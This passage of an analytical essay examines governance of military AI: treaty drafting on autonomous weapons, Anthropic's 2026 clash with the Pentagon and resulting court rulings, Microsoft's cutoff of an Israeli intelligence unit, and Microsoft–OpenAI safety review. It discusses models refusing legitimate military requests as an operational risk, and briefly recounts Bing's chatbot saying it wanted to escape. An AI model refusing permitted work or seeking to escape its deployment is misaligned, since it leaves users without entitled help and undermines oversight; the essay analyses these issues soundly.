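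The wording about express requests and exclusive control would prevent even less. Few officers would need to ask for autonomy by name, because they would ask for a result and the ally's operator or software would choose the mode. Control would rarely be exclusive either, since one state may own the drone, another supply the target data and a company write the updates. The Dutch officer could therefore comply fully with a copied Article 21 while Dutch requests led to autonomous attacks that the Netherlands had banned.

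A better clause would require the member to ask which mode its ally intends to use, and to withhold the request if it gets no answer. The strike order could record the mode, and the drone's log could show any later change. Turkey has said that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, but a record of the mode would reveal neither. An ally might still refuse because the log would show how its drones handle jamming. Partners that build software together, as Australia, Britain and the United States do under the AUKUS defence pact, should find it easier to learn which modes exist. Other states could adopt the same rule now as a national caveat.

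Urgent requests would be the hardest cases. Troops under rocket fire can't wait long for an answer about software, so allies would have to agree beforehand which modes each drone may use to support each country's forces. If jamming then disabled the agreed mode, the officer would have to choose between breaking the treaty and leaving the troops without help.

Even a well-drafted clause of this kind would not settle who owes compensation. The cluster munitions treaty requires each member to care for victims in areas under its own jurisdiction, whoever dropped the bombs, and asks other members to help if they can. The December draft on autonomous weapons requires states to investigate possible violations and says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It does not divide responsibility between the state that asked for a strike and the state whose drone chose the target.

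## Suppliers that restrict military customers: Anthropic and Microsoft

A supplier's usage policy can set limits that no treaty or statute requires, and can forbid uses that the customer's government considers lawful, though the supplier may be unable to check whether the customer complies. Anthropic relied on such a policy in 2026, when it refused to let the American military use its Claude model for two purposes. Microsoft relied on its terms of service in 2025, when it cut off some of the services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using.

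### How Claude reached the Pentagon

Military users got Claude through other companies. In November 2024, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Claude also ran inside Palantir's Maven. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these arrangements, mostly from undisputed facts. In July 2025, the Pentagon also signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

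The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. The software in Claude Gov was much weaker. It scored prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The partner companies had to accept the usage policy, so it applied to their use of the model as well. By January 2026 the military version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

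Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model was running on military systems, it could not change the model or shut it down. It also could not update Claude unnoticed, because a new version replaces the old one entirely, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each version before approving it. The Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time.

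Anthropic therefore had to learn about military uses from the customer, its partners or the press. An Anthropic executive once asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's role in a military operation, and the Pentagon took this as questioning whether the use was proper. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told officials that the company had no objection, and the government never identified any attempt to stop the operation. Unlike Anthropic, a red-card holder asking this kind of question before a strike would have a right to an answer.

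### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's demands

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", including by contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had different reasons for restricting each use. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model might one day make that untrue. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and browsing histories, then use a model to combine them into profiles of millions of people. More reliable software would make that easier,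 so this objection would still apply as Claude improved.

The negotiators also discussed exceptions. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. Exceptions make a fixed limit more flexible, but an officer may not have time to request one by phone during a missile attack.

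In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by labeling the company a supply chain risk, or he might treat Claude as essential by invoking the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide it without the restrictions.

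Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an army boot supplier from using Claude to answer customer emails.

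### Two designations under two statutes

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress designed both to deal with threats from foreign adversaries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The government had never publicly used the older law against a company. It had publicly used the newer one only once, in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

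| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond, but an agency can act first in urgent cases |
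| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck it down on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld it, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, so two courts were reviewing the same dispute under different definitions. The newer law's definition is easier for the government to satisfy because it refers to a person rather than an adversary, and a domestic company with a public grievance is hard to describe as an adversary.

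### Why Judge Lin struck one down

Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a system. Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms, and in her view a vendor does not become a potential adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

She also found that the Pentagon's account of the danger had changed. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but a week later he filed another that discussed only the danger from future versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new model before delivering it. Lin answered that many software vendors could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon tested each model and decided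 when to install it. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the department must explain to Congress which ones it considered. Hegseth did not discuss any in his letters to Congress. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

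On the constitutional claims, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which breached the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his memo about its behaviour in the press. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk. That part of her reasoning is less convincing because the department's insistence on "any lawful use" was new, so its earlier tolerance is weak evidence of how it would have treated a quiet refusal in 2026.

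Lin's ruling also blocked the agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban and struck down Hegseth's order to military contractors, which the government conceded had no legal basis. The ruling did not entitle Anthropic to the Pentagon's business. She said repeatedly that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

### Why the appeals court upheld the other

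In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way.

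Their main worry was about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic cannot switch off a model that is already running on military systems, and the government had stopped claiming in San Francisco that it could. But a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without any action by Anthropic. If a planner asks Claude for the fastest way to cut power to a district during a raid, for example, the model might decline because the question resembles one about sabotage, and the planner would lose time. Tests before installation should catch common refusals but could easily miss rare ones.

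The majority's concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it looks thin. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The concern is also only loosely connected to the two disputed limits, which were contract terms. Deleting a contract term does not change how a model behaves, so a model supplied for "all lawful uses" could also refuse an urgent request. The government's better argument is that a company that feels strongly about a limit may train later models to observe it, and the customer might discover this at a bad moment.

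The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential, not to punish the company for its views on AI regulation. They thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin had to consider the presidential ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases and came with insults. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower decision about what the department and its contractors could put into its systems. Even so, both courts were judging the motives of the same officials in the same week, and it is hard to see how both can be right.

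Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Her dissent concerned the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and she evidently thought Anthropic fell outside it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

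### What has happened since

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

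For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Under Lin's ruling, those contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business. The government can also appeal that ruling. At both sides' request, its appeal of her earlier, temporary order had been on hold until the Washington court decided.

Anthropic has lost business because of its refusal, though it is unclear how much. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin's temporary order suspended most of them within a month. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the remaining designation while it considered the case. It called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war. The ruling also affects other suppliers.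 The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors.

### What rival laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military systems within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its statement, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, listed red lines close to Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance and against using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published contract wording was weaker. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

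Suppose the Pentagon wants to use a model to choose targets for a swarm of drones without a person approving each one. Anthropic's policy would forbid this even if it were lawful. Under OpenAI's published wording, whether this was allowed would depend on what the Pentagon's own policy required. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean that a person approves each target. OpenAI said its contract referred to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the department could not loosen the limit later by rewriting its policy, but this helps only if the existing policy is strict enough. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March that excluded the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

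OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. If these protections work as described, OpenAI accepted a less strict contract but kept more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. Outsiders cannot check how the layer performs on classified systems.

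Other laboratories reportedly accepted broader terms. Axios reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, *The Information* reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. According to that report, the contract stated that Google's models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Such a statement of intent records what the parties expect, but it gives the supplier much less to rely on than a binding restriction would if the customer later does something else.

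### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military began over a use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that had already been going on for years. In August 2025 Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the *Guardian* that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications much like the American National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Their investigation, conducted jointly with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

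According to their account, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and the unit began using the system in 2022, in a separate area of Azure built for it. The system collected calls from ordinary people in Gaza and the West Bank, and staff described its aim as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the military held about 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and a smaller amount in Ireland. Intelligence sources said that officers planning an air strike in a crowded area would listen to the calls of people nearby. Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

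Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. It also said it had given the Israeli government emergency help after the Hamas attack of October 2023, approving some requests and denying others. So Microsoft had refused individual uses before, at least when the customer had to request them.

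After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. The reviewers examined the company's own records, including accounts, internal documents, and staff emails and messages. They did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft's privacy commitments protect them. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that this evidence supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said the company did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. The ministry's other contracts and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

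A cloud company can evidently learn a lot about a customer without reading its files. Its billing records show how much the customer stores and where, and its engineers may know why the customer wanted an unusual design. Anthropic had no comparable records for Claude Gov, since the model ran on other companies' platforms. Microsoft could also turn off its services. But it already had much of this evidence when it told the public in May that it had found nothing, which suggests that the first reviewers did not ask the right questions or the right people.

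The refusal came too late to do much about the recordings. Microsoft acted seven weeks after Davies and Abraham published their August article, but they reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European servers within days of publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. In August the military had said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Smith reported from Microsoft's own accounts.

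In its announcement, Microsoft offered nothing to the people whose calls the unit had recorded. Most of them could not have proved that their calls had been recorded, because only the unit and its files could show whose calls it had kept.

### The Nimbus contract

Israel seems to have foreseen this kind of refusal. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon for cloud services across its government. In October 2025 Davies and Abraham reported, from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the contract forbids the companies from restricting how Israeli agencies, including the military and security services, use the cloud services. The companies may not suspend access even if an agency breaks their ordinary terms of service, and they could face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract if they did. According to the report, Israeli officials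 wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists would press the companies to leave.

The documents also describe a secret signal for cases where a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone. The company is supposed to pay Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon denied that they evade legal orders, and Israel's finance ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it makes companies break the law. Google has also said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That statement and the documents' account of the contract could both be literally true if the ministries accept the policy and Google gives up the power to enforce it by cutting off access.

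*The Intercept* reported in May 2025 that, before Google signed its contract with Israel, an internal assessment had warned that the company would have little insight into how Israel used the technology and would not be allowed to restrict that use.

Suppose reporters found the same archive of phone calls on each company's servers. Microsoft could suspend the service under its standard terms, as it did. Google or Amazon would have to choose between tolerating the archive and breaching a billion-dollar contract. A company in Anthropic's position could protest and withhold its next model, but the model already installed would keep working.

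### Should a supplier have a veto?

The main argument for a supplier's limits is that the supplier knows its product. Anthropic knows a lot about when Claude fails because it tests the model continually, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserves attention even from people who dislike the company's politics. A manufacturer that said its helicopter was unsafe above a certain weight would not normally be accused of interfering in military decisions. The argument gives less support to the surveillance limit, which rests on a view about what a democracy ought to do. Amodei may be right about that, but a model developer has no special expertise in it.

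Another argument for supplier restrictions is that law often changes slowly, so a supplier can hold back a new use while lawmakers decide whether it is acceptable. A supplier can also refuse when the people at risk have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank could not vote out the Israeli government that recorded their calls, so democratic accountability offered them little protection.

The case for leaving decisions to elected governments is strongest at home and in war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", he said in a statement published by AFPI. Voters can't remove Anthropic's board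 as they can a president. A supplier could also use such a veto for worse purposes, such as blocking weapons for a country whose government had taxed it. If the maker of every component in a targeting system imposed its own moral code, officers would struggle to know what they were allowed to do.

These objections apply much more to a company that cuts off a service in the middle of a battle than to one that states its limits before signing, when the government can still choose another supplier. Anthropic's conduct was much closer to stating limits in advance. Its limits had been in the policy from the start, it could not interrupt a deployed model, and it offered to help with a handover. However, its reported suggestion of a real-time phone call would have brought it somewhat closer to refusing mid-battle.

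The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in refusing those terms, and both courts accepted that it could buy from another supplier. It is much harder to defend using a law against sabotage, or a boycott by unrelated businesses, to punish a supplier for offering terms the buyer disliked. If that becomes normal, suppliers will be less willing to mention their doubts about their products.

One supplier's refusal rarely stops a determined customer. The Pentagon had several other laboratories to choose from, and within days Unit 8200 was reportedly considering another cloud provider. As with a red card, refusing mainly keeps the refuser out of the operation. It may still delay the customer and draw attention to the use, and Microsoft's decision did both. A limit shared by all the leading suppliers would be far more effective, but it would give a few companies much more power over a government, and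 competition authorities might object to the agreement.

### Should a supplier that can refuse also be liable?

A supplier can forbid a use in its usage policy, but to prevent harm it must also be able to find out about the use and stop it. Microsoft could do both to some extent, while Anthropic could do neither once Claude was installed on military systems. It seems fair that a company with a say over how customers use its technology should answer for the harm it allows, but if courts treated a written limit alone as control, suppliers would have a good reason to remove their limits.

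Liability should therefore depend on what the supplier knew and what it could still do. Suppose an army uses a cloud translation service to pick targets from intercepted messages. On 1 March the provider receives credible evidence that mistranslations are killing civilians. It could suspend the service within a week but does nothing until June. Families of people killed in February would have a weak claim based on the failure to suspend, because the provider did not yet know about the problem, while families of people killed in April would have a much stronger one. The April families would still have to show that suspension would have made a difference, and the provider would argue that the army could have switched to a rival.

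On this approach, Microsoft would have had most to answer for if it had kept the Israeli service running after August 2025. How much it should answer for before then depends on what its staff knew, which nobody outside the company can fully judge. Google and Amazon are a harder case, because if losing the power to refuse also removed their liability, the Nimbus terms would benefit the suppliers as well as the customer. A better rule would let courts assess a company's decision to sign if it knew of a serious and specific risk and still gave up its only means of responding to it. General worries about a customer should not be enough, because almost any government could misuse storage space.

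American law currently protects many military suppliers. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine co-pilot who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The rule fits a helicopter better than a general language model, which the developer designs for everyone and the military then adapts. It is unclear how courts would apply it to Claude.

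The condition about warnings is still a useful model. Amodei told the Pentagon in detail, by email, where Claude might fail. If the department had used it in an autonomous weapon anyway, the department should have borne most of the responsibility for a predictable failure. A supplier that hid the same test results to win the contract would deserve no such protection. Dividing responsibility this way gives companies a reason to warn customers about their products' weaknesses, provided that the government does not treat the warning itself as a threat to national security.

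## Jointly built models: Microsoft with OpenAI, and the AUKUS countries

In its dispute with the Israeli military, Microsoft was a supplier that could switch off services running on its own machines. Its partnership with OpenAI is closer. OpenAI has trained its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft builds them into its products, so the companies can agree on conditions before a model exists. Australia, Britain and the United States can also agree in advance on conditions for the algorithms they share for finding submarines. But co-developers often each hold a copy of what they have built, so one partner can use it without waiting for the other to agree.

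### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed their most capable models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft explained the procedure, which dates from 2021, in a 2023 submission for the British government's AI Safety Summit:

1. The companies agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before anyone put it into a product.
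2. Staff wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. This could include tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave.
3. The board reviewed these documents and what the model could do.
4. Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product, where it could add filters and other protections.

Both companies took part in the board, but they do not seem to have published its membership, thresholds or voting rules. The voting rules would show whether either company had a veto. If each had half the seats, for example, either could block a release that needed majority approval, but neither could stop a release alone if stopping it took a majority.

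It is also unclear what the safety board could do to a company that ignored it. Reviews of this kind were new, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. She said the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

### The Bing test in India

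In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, later told the *New York Times* that some colleagues believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval. According to the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

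Microsoft has given several accounts of its tests in India. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that users there had apparently encountered the chatbot months before its launch. That month, Microsoft said the tests had used "earlier models", according to Semafor. When the *New York Times* published Kokotajlo's account in June 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed the GPT-4 test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

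Shaw also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" approved GPT-4 technology before Microsoft first released it in early 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's submission to the British government, which dated the joint board's procedures to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed. The board may simply have changed its name or form in between.

Madhyamam was summarising an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, Microsoft went ahead despite its partner's objection, which is more than overlooking a procedure. It would also mean that somebody at OpenAI knew about the plan, whereas Kokotajlo said the board found out from complaints about Bing. Both accounts could be true if the people who gave the advice assumed Microsoft had followed it.

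OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the whole company, did not hear about the test from its chief executive, Sam Altman. One director, Tasha McCauley, was leaving a meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to the *New Yorker* article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

Two other accounts suggest that Altman gave colleagues wrong information about the joint board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drawing on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her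 that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. OpenAI's own staff, like Microsoft, could therefore bypass the board, and the people best placed to object might not find out.

Neither company is known to have been penalized for the breach. The Indian users did not know they were testing an unreleased model, and it is unclear whether any of them suffered a loss. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, and the test was one of the red flags behind that decision, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Altman, who returned within days, is the only executive known to have lost a job partly over the test, although Microsoft ran it.

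### OpenAI's warning before the Bing launch

Before Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot in February 2023, OpenAI reportedly urged it to move slowly because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* cites the *Wall Street Journal* for this. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, and within days it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it was in love with him. A month later, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 all along (Fortune, 2023).

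Microsoft and OpenAI had tested the model for safety together, and specialists had then tried to break the Bing version over many rounds. Microsoft released it to a limited group first and used filters and limits on conversation length to manage the risks. A limited release can reveal problems that testers miss, and Microsoft could change Bing quickly because it ran the service itself.

But if Shaw was right that a joint board approved this release, OpenAI's warning had less effect than a red card would have. OpenAI's representatives may have voted for a launch that worried their colleagues, or Microsoft may have had enough votes to go ahead without them. The warning may also have reached Microsoft's engineers but not the board.

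OpenAI probably could not have stopped Bing by technical means either. According to Lokmat Times, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a few teams at Microsoft had access to the models' code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but most did not. A few teams are enough to run a model, and a company with the weights can also retrain it.

### Contracts over the most advanced models

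The companies' contracts gave OpenAI a more drastic way to refuse Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the early agreements, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's directors decided when the company had reached it. The directors could in principle have kept the most powerful models from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI.

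This clause was unsuited to settling an argument about one product, because invoking it would have affected the whole commercial relationship. It was more like a state's withdrawal from a coalition than a red card. The contract's definition of AGI also seems to have had little to do with danger. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the companies had tied AGI to a system's ability to earn about $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a model that helped people make biological weapons would not count as AGI unless it could also earn that much.

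Microsoft had its own power to block any OpenAI merger. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wanted the Microsoft deal to preserve that promise. As the deal was closing, he found the provision that gave Microsoft its blocking power. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

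In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that requires an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) did not say who would sit on the panel or who would choose its members. The panel protects Microsoft if OpenAI might declare AGI for commercial reasons, such as to end its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI's directors also can no longer trigger the clause on their own.

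In February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged, according to Willison's history of the clause. Two months later they removed most of the clause's effects. The table compares the October terms with those OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
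| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
| Cloud services that can offer OpenAI's models to other developers | Only Azure until AGI, except for American national security customers | Any, though OpenAI's products normally appear on Azure first |

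The title of Field's article, *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, states the obvious conclusion. But the panel might still matter for the research rights, because OpenAI did not mention them in April. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again, but the main change it described, the end of exclusivity, was already part of the April agreement. The April terms appear to still apply in December 2026.

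OpenAI has therefore agreed to license Microsoft models that do not exist yet. In October the companies said that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", but they did not explain what these were or who would judge them. Microsoft's research rights also covered models meant only for internal use, so OpenAI could not necessarily have withheld a model from Microsoft by keeping it internal.

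Microsoft has given up some influence too. Since October 2025, OpenAI has been free to sell to American national security agencies through any cloud company. It can also publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Microsoft remains a major shareholder, with about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025. This stake may give it some say, but it also gives Microsoft a financial reason to want releases to go ahead.

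The companies did not mention the Deployment Safety Board when they announced either agreement. It is unclear whether the board still reviews new models, or whether Microsoft would break its contract by releasing one without approval.

### What the AUKUS countries share

The best-known part of the AUKUS defence pact of 2021 will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under a second part, Pillar II, Australia, Britain and the United States develop other military technology together, including AI for the P-8, a Boeing patrol aircraft that all three fly. Breaking Defense (2024) counted 120 P-8s in the American fleet, 12 in the Australian and nine in the British.

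A P-8 crew drops floating sensors called sonobuoys, which pick up underwater sound and send it to the aircraft by radio. Operators then try to distinguish submarines from whales, waves and merchant ships. The shared algorithms analyse the same data and can find and identify submarines faster than operators working alone, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In late 2023, British algorithms processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time, according to Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. In July 2025, during the exercise Talisman Sabre, an Australian P-8 first used algorithms the three countries developed together.

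The countries share data as well as software. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that each could now process data from the others' sonobuoys. Even close allies usually guard such data, because it shows where a country has placed its sensors, how sensitive they are and which submarines it is following.

A partner may have access to the software but not to everything the sensors record. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asked who in AUKUS gets raw data and who gets only a finished assessment. Australia could test whether an American update recognises submarines correctly if it had the raw recordings. With only the assessment, it would have to trust the update, much as the Dutch had to trust the American file on Hawija.

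The three governments do not seem to have published who may retrain the P-8 algorithms, or whether one partner needs another's consent to change them. In a separate AUKUS trial in 2023, they retrained models while the drones carrying them were in flight, and exchanged models between countries, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The trial does not show that they update the P-8 software this way, but if they did, a lawyer on the ground would have no time to review a new version before a crew used it.

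### Legal reviews when a partner updates the software

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This requirement is in Article 36, from which the British disarmament group takes its name. Australia and Britain have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

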